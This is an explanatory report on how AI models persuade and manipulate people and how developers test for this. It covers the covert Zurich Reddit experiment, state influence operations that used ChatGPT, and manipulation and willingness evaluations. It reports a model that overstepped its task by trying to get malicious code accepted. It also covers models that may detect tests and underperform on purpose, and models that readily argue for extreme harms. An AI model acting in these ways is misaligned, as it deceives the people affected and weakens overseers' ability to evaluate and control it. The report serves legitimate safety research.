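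It also provides little evidence about reasoning, because the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, ran with thinking off, and only 28 per cent of participants ever switched to Claude Sonnet 5, which had thinking on. In a separate test of open conversations before the launch, Claude moved people by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek by 0.56, but these models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

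Even a tiny shift in opinion can matter when a chatbot has a very large number of users. If ten million of them were on the other side of an issue, a shift of one percentage point would mean 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. Only the company that runs a popular chatbot could do this, not someone with an account.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Velez and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part in a study, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested models on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used a largely automatic process to comment on posts in the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. According to the abstract of their study, *Can AI Change Your View?*, their accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025.

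1. A model discarded posts that called for knowledge of events after 2023.
2. Software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three kinds of reply. A generic reply used only the post itself. A personalised one also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.
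3. The models wrote 16 drafts, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winning draft, and one of the accounts posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic replies 17 per cent, and replies from the specially trained model 9 per cent. Other users' comments earned one about 3 per cent of the time. The gap between personalised and generic replies could easily be due to chance, which fits the small benefit of personal data in the political experiments. According to the abstract, no user raised the suspicion that an AI had written the comments.

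The comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Each of their comments was the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including low-effort ones. The researchers also dropped more than half of their observations because someone had later deleted the post. Most importantly, these posters had asked strangers to change their minds, so e was already close to 1. If the three groups were roughly equal in size, the accounts earned about 70 deltas in four months. This is good evidence that models can persuade real people in a public discussion, but it does not show that they could hold the attention of people who had not asked for an argument.

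The experiment is open to serious ethical objections because the forum's users had not consented and the researchers planned to tell them only after it ended. The accounts also used false identities. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) lists AIs that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics committee had approved the study and the researchers had reviewed every comment for harmful content, but neither check prevented this. The researchers scrapped the study after a public backlash.

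Some of the deltas may also reflect the invented identities rather than the quality of the reasoning, because claiming to have lived through an event gives a person authority on it that an argument alone would not.

### What operators have done with models

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT, rating their impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, an operation scores 1 if it stays within one community or platform and 6 if it leads to a policy response, violence or some other concrete action. None of the first five operations scored above 2, but some later ones have scored much higher.

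| Operation | What it produced | Known effect | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, data centres | Comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices | Little traction | 1 |
| Philippines | Floods of comments to simulate popular support | Very few likes, replies or shares | 2 |
| China, Latin American media | Long articles criticising the US, and posts attacking a Chinese critic | Newspapers or websites published the articles; the posts got minimal engagement | 4 |
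| Russia, "Dark Clark" | Internal reports, fake leaked documents, scripts for audio recordings | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* reports the data-centre campaign's rating. Blog Watch's *OpenAI cracks down on AI-Generated Propaganda in the Philippines* describes the comment floods, which came mostly from blank profiles with no followers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* is the source for the third case and adds that the operators may have paid to have the articles published.

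Dark Clark, which OpenAI described in October 2026, was the first Category 5 operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre's local employees did not know whom they were working for. They seem to have written much of its published research themselves, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

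ChatGPT played a modest role for an operation with that rating. The operators used it mostly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it for campaign material. The exceptions were the forged documents and audio scripts, some of which circulated online. The operation shows that people who use AI can reach a large audience, but this one owed much of its reach to an organisation with staff, a website and a plausible name.

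OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation at the same time. Seven fake journalists pitched articles about the conflict between the US and Iran to small and medium-sized publications. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of them. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, draft the pitches and write batches of comments for social media. Antoniuk notes that the comments attracted few likes, views or replies. With the same model, the operators did far better through publications that already had readers than through accounts that had to find their own.

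OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a third false front, a supposed institute in Israel whose "sovereignty" index made Russia look good. The institute used the names of real scholars, including at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts. None of them had heard of it, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. This campaign was less successful and seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

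These ratings are rough. OpenAI first gave Category 3 to an operation that made videos with an AI newsreader, mainly because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites. In a later report, OpenAI acknowledged that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and other researchers had shown that the partnerships were probably fictional. The most popular video had 63,300 views and the least popular had 87, but view counts do not measure whether viewers believed what they saw. The reports also cover only people OpenAI caught using its own models. Anyone running an open-weight model on private computers would not appear in them, and the most careful operators are probably the hardest to catch.

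Fraud needs a much smaller audience, since a single victim can be worth the effort. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who used its models to apply for remote technology jobs under false identities. Their looping scripts produced credible résumés for many different jobs, with matching work histories, education and references. The UK government's AI Security Institute includes similar cases in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). It cites a Google threat-intelligence report on state-linked actors who used AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and a United Nations report on extremist groups that used AI to scale up recruitment. The institute says its examples do not show how effective such influence is.

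### Cheap text and coordinated personas

In most of the documented influence operations, people used ChatGPT for writing, translation or clerical work. This makes each message cheaper to produce and lets Russian or Persian speakers post in fluent English. It does not by itself increase N or e, as the ignored comments in the Philippines show. None of these tasks needs much reasoning, so they are weak evidence that better reasoning in particular will make misuse worse.

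A planning agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) could also decide which communities to join, give each of many personas a consistent life story, have the personas support one another, and change its approach when people stop replying. Better reasoning would probably help with all of this.

Parts of such a system already exist. The Zurich software selected its targets, profiled some of them, and wrote and ranked the replies, though a person checked each reply. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as US-based Chinese immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors. They used these personas to encourage a former Chinese police officer living in the US to speak about American policy failures. They also used ChatGPT to help automate and scale the work, although ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on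 one of their targets.

The AI Security Institute reports a different kind of case from the summer of 2026. A model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it was permitted to do and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Nobody had asked it to do this, so it was a failure of alignment rather than misuse, but it shows that a model may use persuasion as one step in a long task.

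*Can AI Change Your View?* warns in its abstract that coordinated networks of AI-run accounts could blend into online communities, since nobody in the forum had suspected the study's accounts. It argues that platforms need to detect such networks, verify content and be more transparent.

Such a network might influence people even if its arguments convince no one. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, counts changing what people think others believe as a form of persuasion. If two hundred invented parents say they have refused a vaccine, a real parent may conclude that refusal is normal. The laboratory experiments, in which one chatbot talks to one person, do not measure this effect.

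There is hardly any evidence yet that influence campaigns of this kind work. Tadepalli mentions one that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, uncovered, in which hundreds of fake accounts argued that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but nobody seems to have measured whether they did. The case of the seven Iranian journalists suggests that a handful of personas can be enough if they only have to convince editors, whose publications already have readers.

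### Why so little influence is visible

Models out-argue champion debaters in experiments, and most models can promote conspiracy theories about as well as they can refute them. So far there is little evidence of comparable effects on elections or public opinion. One common explanation concerns attention, and another concerns what researchers have not yet tested.

Tadepalli thinks experiments measure persuasion where it is easiest. Participants have volunteered their time, probably do not hold their views very strongly, and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source. A political canvasser, by contrast, first has to get people to listen. Tadepalli points to the 2026 midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that spending and lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about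 four points. If the advertisements had produced a late swing, the polls would probably have underestimated the Republicans instead.

This is weak evidence about chatbots, because advertisements made with AI are still one-way messages, and the experiments found that conversation works better. Many other things affect an election, so the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. The 1.7 per cent reply rate is more relevant because it measures e directly, although it comes from one campaign. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report, in which no operation scored above Category 2, but the later Category 4 and 5 cases weaken that part of the argument.

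Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning. A model can produce arguments for almost nothing, so the saving should be far greater than 25 to 52 per cent if argument were the main expense. Most of the remaining cost is for finding people and getting them to listen, which a better argument does not reduce.

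Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, agrees that the visible effects are small and puts current models somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at real-world persuasion. But Linch thinks experiments may understate what the models can do, because studies lag behind the newest models and ethical rules keep researchers from trying the methods a ruthless actor would use. The Zurich accounts, which lied freely, ranked around the 98th percentile of users by how often they earned deltas. In OpenAI's test, GPT-4o's arguments ranked around the 78th percentile of arguments by hired raters' scores, so the two figures are not really comparable. Linch's more general point does not depend on them. Malicious operators are not bound by research ethics, so an unethical experiment may be a better guide to misuse than an ethical one.

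Linch's own evidence is also somewhat reassuring. As far as Linch can tell, people in persuasion-heavy industries use language models no more than other office workers do. If models were already as good as professionals at most persuasive work, one would expect these people to have adopted them as eagerly as programmers have.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as persuasive skill. Simon and Tadepalli treat attention as an external limit on a persuader, however good the arguments are. Linch counts the ability to capture attention, build relationships and start movements as part of persuasion. If Linch is right, a more capable model could raise N and e as well as s, and today's low numbers would be a poor guide to the next few years. If attention is scarce no matter who seeks it, better models will mostly compete with one another for the same limited supply.

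An experiment could tell these possibilities apart by giving models of different ability to users of the same chatbot and measuring whether the number of openings changes, or the gain from each one. Velez and colleagues found a small hint in simulated conversations, where Claude Sonnet 5 argued its assigned side in 53 of 60 openings and DeepSeek V3.2 in 45. But a real test would have to assign the models at random to people who use them for months. It should include a model trained to persuade and an issue that participants care about. If the more capable model found no more openings and gained no more from each one, that would support the attention explanation.

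Campaign texts offer a more direct way to measure e. A campaign could randomly assign voters to receive texts from a chatbot or a volunteer, tell them which it was, and record how many replied, how long they stayed in the conversation, and whether their opinions had changed a month later. If voters ignored both equally, the chatbot's skill at arguing would hardly matter. Social-media companies could also publish how many real people saw and answered the fake accounts they remove, with separate counts for before and after the operators switched to a better model.

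Such experiments would have to be large. Judging by the precision Velez and colleagues achieved, it would take about 2,800 people per model to distinguish a model with an effect of 0.034 standard deviations from one with twice that effect. The main comparison in their experiment included 2,566 people in total.

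## How persuasion and manipulation are tested before release

A developer must decide whether to release a model before anyone can measure its effect on an election or a vaccination campaign. The tests that inform this decision measure three things: willingness (whether a model will argue for something harmful at all), propensity (here, how often it uses manipulative techniques) and efficacy (how much people change).

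In tests at its low reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed about 90 per cent of instructions to persuade someone in favour of extreme harms such as mass murder or human trafficking. In conversations about public policy, 30 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use them, and 9 per cent when it was not. Yet it won over similar shares of the people who had initially disagreed, 49 per cent with those instructions and 46 per cent without them.

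Counting techniques alone would make the first set of instructions seem more than three times as dangerous as the second. A test that measured only whether people changed their minds about policy would miss the model's willingness to argue for mass murder. The 90 per cent figure does not show whether those arguments would persuade anyone.

### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

The policy figures come from Akbulut and colleagues, who tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They ran nine studies using the same procedure, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

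1. The participant gives a starting view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, this is support for a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, it is how to divide a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, it is a preference between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works fast but leaves some users groggy and a slower one that does not.
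2. Software assigns the participant at random to one of three groups. Under explicit steering, Gemini has a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative techniques. Under non-explicit steering, it has a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The control group has no chatbot and reads a set of cards that favour one side.
3. People in the two chatbot groups exchange at least five rounds of messages with the model.
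4. The participant gives a final view on the same scale.
5. The participant then has two chances to act on it. One costs nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The other involves a small bonus, which the participant can donate, invest or exchange for a trial of the supplement.
6. A video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz reveal what was really going on. The researchers had invented the charities, the funds and the supplements.

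The researchers counted people as having changed sides if they had disagreed with the assigned position and then crossed the midpoint of 50. They counted people who were neutral or already leaned towards the position as having strengthened their view only if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone who started at 40 and heard arguments against a policy had to finish at 20 or below.

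The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. Each cell lists the figures for explicit steering, non-explicit steering and cards, in that order.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 49 / 46 / 31 | 65 / 62 / 35 | 55 / 41 / 46 |
| Strengthened view | 56 / 55 / 47 | 49 / 42 / 17 | 59 / 50 / 58 |
| Free commitment | 40 / 39 / 34 | 20 / 19 / 17 | 21 / 21 / 20 |
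| Commitment of money | 15 / 15 / 12 | 62 / 60 / 52 | 11 / 10 / 10 |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where it also led more people to invest their bonus. In the policy studies, it changed views and produced more signatures, but the increase in donations could be due to chance. In health, it had no detectable effect on actions. Under non-explicit steering there, it strengthened fewer views than the cards did.

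Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. If a people in a chatbot group show an outcome and b do not, and c people in the control group show it and d do not, then

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

In finance, 316 people strengthened their view under explicit steering and 328 did not, compared with 99 and 489 after reading the cards. The shares were 49 and 17 per cent, so the share under steering was about three times as high. The odds ratio is larger, at (316/328) / (99/489) = 4.76, because it divides the number who strengthened their view by the number who did not, rather than by everyone in the group.

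An odds ratio also depends on how persuasive the cards are. The health cards, which looked like focus-group reviews, strengthened 58 per cent of views, while the finance cards, written as analysts' opinions, strengthened only 17 per cent. A larger share of people who talked to the explicitly steered model strengthened their view in health (59 per cent) than in finance (49 per cent), even though the odds ratio was higher in finance. Strong cards therefore explain part of the weak result in health, as the researchers acknowledge. But the chatbot may also have been worse in health. Participants rated it less knowledgeable and more repetitive there than in the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training on medical topics made it stick closely to the information it had.

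Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12. In health and policy, Indian participants strengthened their views less often but were more willing to commit themselves or their money. Akbulut and colleagues cite these differences as a reason to test manipulation in every region where people will use a model. However, the comparisons combine all three groups, including the people who only read cards, so the differences could mean that Indian participants are more willing to sign petitions in general, not that a chatbot affects them differently. A separate odds ratio for each country would be better evidence.

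### Manipulative techniques and changes of mind

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model read the policy conversations and mark eight techniques. The three most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning an out-group. The other five were casting doubt on the participant's sources of information, casting doubt on the participant's perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency.

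Explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with at least one manipulative technique, but in the policy studies it did not significantly improve any of the four outcomes. In health, 55 per cent of people changed sides under explicit steering, compared with 41 per cent under non-explicit steering. Across all three subjects, explicit steering did significantly better in three of 12 comparisons. Manipulative instructions therefore help in some settings, but the number of techniques is not a reliable guide to success. The evidence on the number of techniques is limited, because the researchers counted them only in the policy conversations and not in health, where the instructions mattered most.

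People were less likely to move towards the model's position when their conversations included appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when they included maligning or doubt about their sources. This does not show that guilt backfires, because the model may have used it when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also made many such comparisons without adjusting for how many they made.

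The model that marked the conversations is another source of uncertainty. It marked 95 per cent of a set of clear examples correctly, but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a harder set. Experts who looked at a few of the hard cases agreed with the model slightly more than chance would predict, and agreed with ordinary raters no more than chance would predict. Marking errors probably can't explain the difference between 30 and 9 per cent, but they could explain a small difference between two models.

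### Whether a model agrees to try

Researchers cannot ethically test whether a model can persuade real participants to join a terrorist group, so *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures only whether models try. In its Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, the model under test is told to persuade a user of a given statement. GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100. Another copy of GPT-4o judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade, and a smaller model identifies refusals.

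The test uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and acts that nearly everyone considers wrong, such as torture. Testing a commercial model takes about ten minutes.

In 2025, every model tested argued for all the harmless statements, and most also argued for conspiracy theories. They differed widely on the clearly harmful statements. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in most cases, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 30 per cent. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini almost always refused on subjects such as trafficking and torture, but so did the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has no reasoning training.

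Kowal and colleagues also turned the 100 harmful statements into direct requests for help with the same acts. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests, but it tried to persuade someone to commit the act in 59 cases. Its safety training seems to have covered helping with a crime much better than persuading someone to commit one.

The scoring is reliable enough to detect differences of this size. GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human raters for 84 per cent of messages overall and 77 per cent on harmful subjects. When the researchers tried four other models as judges, the rate at which GPT-4o attempted persuasion on harmful subjects ranged from 56 to 65 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the user, it ranged from 57 to 74 per cent. The judges could not reliably grade how strongly a message tried to persuade, so the test records only whether it tried.

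*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the test with newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the clearly harmful statements. They also declined to argue for conspiracy theories and for weakening human control 15 to 20 per cent of the time, where earlier versions had almost always complied. Gemini 3 Pro argued for nearly everything, including the worst acts on the list, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so in only 35 per cent of these cases.

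Gemini's rate of about 90 per cent applies to low reasoning. With high reasoning it fell to about 25 per cent, below the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two models stayed near zero at both settings, so more reasoning does not reduce harmful persuasion in every model, and it did not increase it in any of these three. The higher figure matters more for misuse, because someone who wants propaganda can choose low reasoning.

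The wording of the instructions mattered less. They told the model that it was taking part in persuasion research and should argue as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade in 75 per cent of the harmful cases.

Kowal and colleagues also found that the compliance rate rose and fell sharply between successive versions of Gemini Pro, with no overall trend. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied less often than Gemini 3 Pro, but the older Gemini 2.0 Flash complied almost every time. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence that the next version, or a smaller model from the same family, will also do well.

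A model that almost never argues for violence may still readily promote false beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly later model, argued for conspiracy theories in nearly every conversation when Costello and colleagues told it to, although their instructions differed from those in the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval.

### Cheaper tests and simulated users

In the first persuasion tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, one group of people supplied prompts and another judged how persuasive the resulting text was, but neither held a conversation with the model. Kowal and colleagues criticise this design because the model cannot tailor its argument to the reader. The lack of conversation may be the more serious omission, since conversation made more difference than personal data in the political experiments of 2025.

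OpenAI also built two tests that use models in place of people. In MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay it tries to get the other to say a particular word. The outcome is easy to check, but it depends on the target model's weaknesses. The ChangeMyView comparison showed that models are poor at predicting which arguments persuade a person.

Akbulut and colleagues review several other automated tests. DarkBench checks single replies for manipulative design patterns, such as flattery and tactics that keep people using a product. OpenDeception simulates whole conversations between models to measure deception. PersuSafety tests whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks and whether outside pressure changes its behaviour. It is practical for developers to run such tests on every version of a model, but the tests cannot measure efficacy because they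 have no human participants whose minds could be changed.

Simulated users can also distort the measurement of propensity. Besides the real conversations, Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial ones in which a language model played a participant with high or low expertise and high or low resistance.

| Instructions to the model | Replies with a manipulative technique, real participants | Replies with a manipulative technique, simulated participants |
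|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the user decide, with no hidden goal | not tested | 1.9% |

Manipulation rates were more than twice as high with simulated users as with real participants. The researchers think this is because the two groups converse differently. Harsher instructions may also have contributed, since the researchers could prompt the model more aggressively when no person would read the replies. Explicit steering produced more manipulation in both groups, so the simulation ranked the instructions correctly but overstated how often the techniques occur. The study tested only one model, so its results don't establish whether simulated users would also rank different models correctly.

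### What developers report at release

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a smaller version of these experiments, which the company ran before release. The study had 610 participants in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a model that was instructed to persuade and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, and the other 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both were more persuasive than the cards on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was well below the level at which its rules call for closer examination.

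Kowal and colleagues disagree with this reading. They note that the estimated odds of changing sides more than doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but there were so few participants that the margins of error covered almost the whole chart. They think the most likely explanation is that the newer model really is more persuasive.

A rough calculation supports their point about sample size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

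$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people. Suppose the older model wins over 46 per cent of the people who disagree with it and the newer one 56 per cent. Each model then needs about 390 such people. Only about 45 per cent of participants in the policy studies started on the opposing side, so that means nearly 900 people per model. Google's test could easily have missed a difference of this size. The later study with 10,101 people does not settle the matter, because it did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro. The increase in persuasiveness remains plausible but unproven.

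Google also had outside testers send an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy, and they found a low overall rate of overtly harmful replies. This may be consistent with FAR.AI's figure of 90 per cent, because an average over many kinds of prompt can be low even if one kind nearly always works, and a person who wants to misuse the model needs only that kind.

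According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the new model did much better than Gemini 3 Pro on tests of reasoning. The company tested it for manipulation in Deep Think, its extended reasoning mode. The highest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. At that ratio, if 31 per cent of people change sides after reading cards, 62 per cent would do so after talking to the model. Reasoning therefore improved clearly with no measured gain in efficacy. This is weak evidence against the warning about better reasoning, because the highest of several uncertain estimates could hide changes in the others.

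The subject tested can matter as much as the choice of model. The release test for Gemini 3 Pro measured petitions and donations, as the policy studies did, and its result of 3.6 was below Google's alert threshold. When Akbulut and colleagues tested the same model on finance, they found an odds ratio of 4.76. If the threshold lies between those two numbers, the model would trigger an alert on finance but not on policy.

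Smaller releases may get no new test of manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) relies on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro because, according to the company, the new model has no meaningful new abilities in the areas it monitors. Reusing results is a reasonable way to save on expensive human studies if efficacy depends mostly on general ability, but it would be a poor way to judge willingness, since the Attempt-to-Persuade results varied so much between versions and between Pro and Flash models.

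Like Google, xAI has tested for harmful manipulation. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists three dual-use abilities that the company assessed. The other two were cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Harm that researchers cannot ethically cause

Participants in Google's experiments risked a few pounds or dollars on invented funds, charities and supplements. Akbulut and colleagues accept these low stakes because inducing serious harm would be indefensible. They treat small effects as a sign of larger risks, and note that minor harm to each person can add up across a society. But people may be easier to sway about an invented supplement than about a medicine they depend on. Participants in the policy experiment also could not leave their browser window to check whether a charity existed, which someone at home could do in seconds.

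In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes the DeepMind study's materials as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but warns that the study's laboratory results do not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. King says DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes topics, including deeply held personal beliefs.

Effective corrections, like those in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, could make persuasion tests on real people easier to justify. If a correction still works weeks later, an ethics committee could allow a stronger attempt at persuasion before it. For subjects such as terrorism, testing whether a model is willing to try to persuade simulated users will probably remain the only option.

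### Tests that do not show a model at its most persuasive

A test of ability should use the methods a capable attacker would use. In its explicit steering condition, Google told the model to use manipulative techniques, but did not use the information prompt or the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues had found effective. A model instructed to frighten people or make them feel guilty may therefore be less persuasive than one an attacker could build, in which case a low score would be falsely reassuring.

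Safety training can also lower the score. If it made Gemini repetitive about health, the poor health result partly reflects the model's safeguards rather than its ability. An attacker who gets around those safeguards could then find the model more capable than its score suggests.

Developers could address both problems by adding test groups in which the model uses the information prompt, sends only the best of several drafts, or runs without safety training, as o1 did in OpenAI's 2024 test of political posts. When they publish results, they should report the effects of both the strongest version and the released one.

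### Results that do not carry over

Results differed across the three subject areas in the DeepMind study, and results in one did not predict results in the others well. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model in the high-stakes settings where people are likely to use it. For a general-purpose chatbot, that could mean dozens of combinations of subject area and country. The study used more than 10,000 participants to test one model in nine combinations.

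A cheaper arrangement would combine the two kinds of test. Automated tests of willingness take minutes, so a developer could run them on every version and at every reasoning setting. It could reserve human studies for major releases, for subjects in which earlier models had large effects, and for versions whose automated results change sharply. Companies could also share a control group. If they all used the same cards and measures, their odds ratios would be comparable, which they are not when each company writes its own. King says Google is releasing everything needed to run its studies, so other companies could adopt its cards.

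These studies also used only text, and a persuasive voice or a fake video might affect people differently. Google plans to study audio, video, images and models that act as agents.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. It might refuse more often than in ordinary use and look safer than it is, or comply because it infers that nobody will come to harm and look more dangerous. The Attempt-to-Persuade instructions make the test easy to recognise by stating that the conversation is part of a study. Removing both that statement and the appeal to argue as if its life depended on it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate from about 90 to 75 per cent. Because the changes were made together, it is unclear which of them mattered.

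Persuasion tests need to check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, because models are getting better at working out their circumstances. Google DeepMind tests this ability, which it calls situational awareness, with 11 tasks that require a model to notice and use details of the system it runs in. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three tasks that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) now covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

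Researchers could run each test twice, once with obvious signs of an experiment and once with instructions and messages copied from real use. Any difference in the results would show how much the model's behaviour depends on those signs. They could also search the model's thinking content for remarks about being tested. Google DeepMind found Gemini 3 Pro's thinking content comprehensible in 99.98 per cent of cases. But a model may not write down everything that influences its answer, so a lack of such remarks is only weak evidence that it hadn't noticed the test.

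### Scores that follow general ability

A model's safety score can improve or worsen because the model has become more capable in general, without any change in how safe it is. On harmful statements in the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, for example, Qwen3-32B often drifted into related points, such as how the police pose as teenagers online to catch abusers, without refusing or trying to persuade. Kowal and colleagues suggest that it may have been hesitant or unable to make the case. If it was unable, a more capable successor could score worse with the same safety training.

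However, general ability does not explain most of the differences in willingness. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more cautious than the much more capable Claude Opus 4, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both more capable and more cautious than the models before them. Those improvements probably came from safety training.

To separate the two, researchers could test many models and fit a simple line,

$$s_i=a+b\,c_i+e_i$$

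where s_i is a model's safety score, c_i is its score on general tests, and a and b are the values that fit best. The remainder, e_i, is the part that general ability does not predict. If nearly every model lies close to the line, the safety test adds little to what a general test already shows. A developer whose new model scores better should also show that e_i has risen, and should count refusals separately from failed attempts.

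### Using a model as a writer

The DeepMind study measures what happens when a model talks directly to the person it is trying to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues state that they did not assess how people use a model to produce content for an influence campaign. But most of the operations that OpenAI has exposed used ChatGPT that way.

Researchers could test whether a model helps people run influence campaigns with a method already used to study biological risks, the randomized trial. Panoplia Laboratories randomly gave some novices access to language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others only the internet, then compared their performance in a laboratory. Google considered the results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. A similar trial for influence campaigns could randomly assign volunteers to a new model, an older one or no model, and ask each to plan and write a harmless campaign,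 such as one for a local library. Researchers could then compare how long the work took, how many editors accepted the resulting articles, and how many readers changed their minds.

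## What reasoning training does to refusals and how safety training responds

Kowal and colleagues found that a model's willingness to argue for harmful causes can change sharply from one version to the next. Reasoning training is one possible reason, because it changes the same parameters that earlier safety training adjusted, and its usual reward does not reinforce refusals. Several teams have measured how often models stop refusing after such training, and others have developed methods to restore refusals.

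### How training on mathematics can weaken refusals

The standard reward depends only on whether the model's final answer is right. No mathematics problem calls for a refusal, so a model that stops refusing harmful requests loses no reward. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can slow this change, but developers calculate it on the training problems, so it protects refusals only indirectly.

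Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive a formula for the end result of such training. They treat a model as having several possible approaches to a prompt, each with its own chance of success. If approach r starts with probability p_old(r) and succeeds with probability g(r), training changes its probability to

$$p_{\text{new}}(r)=\frac{p_{\text{old}}(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{\sum_{r'}p_{\text{old}}(r')\,e^{g(r')/\beta}}$$

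where β is the weight of the drift penalty. Successful approaches become more common, and a smaller β makes the shift larger.

To see how this could affect refusals, consider a hypothetical model that uses two approaches equally often on every kind of prompt. The cautious approach first considers whether to help at all. It solves 40 per cent of mathematics problems and refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests. The direct approach starts solving at once, and it solves 60 per cent of the problems but refuses only 35 per cent of the harmful requests. With β at 0.1, training on mathematics multiplies the odds of the direct approach by e² (about 7.4), so the trained model uses it 88 per cent of the time.

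Now suppose the developer mixes harmful requests into the training and adds half the refusal rate to the reward. The cautious approach gets a reward of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.875 and the direct approach gets 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.775, so training favours the cautious approach.

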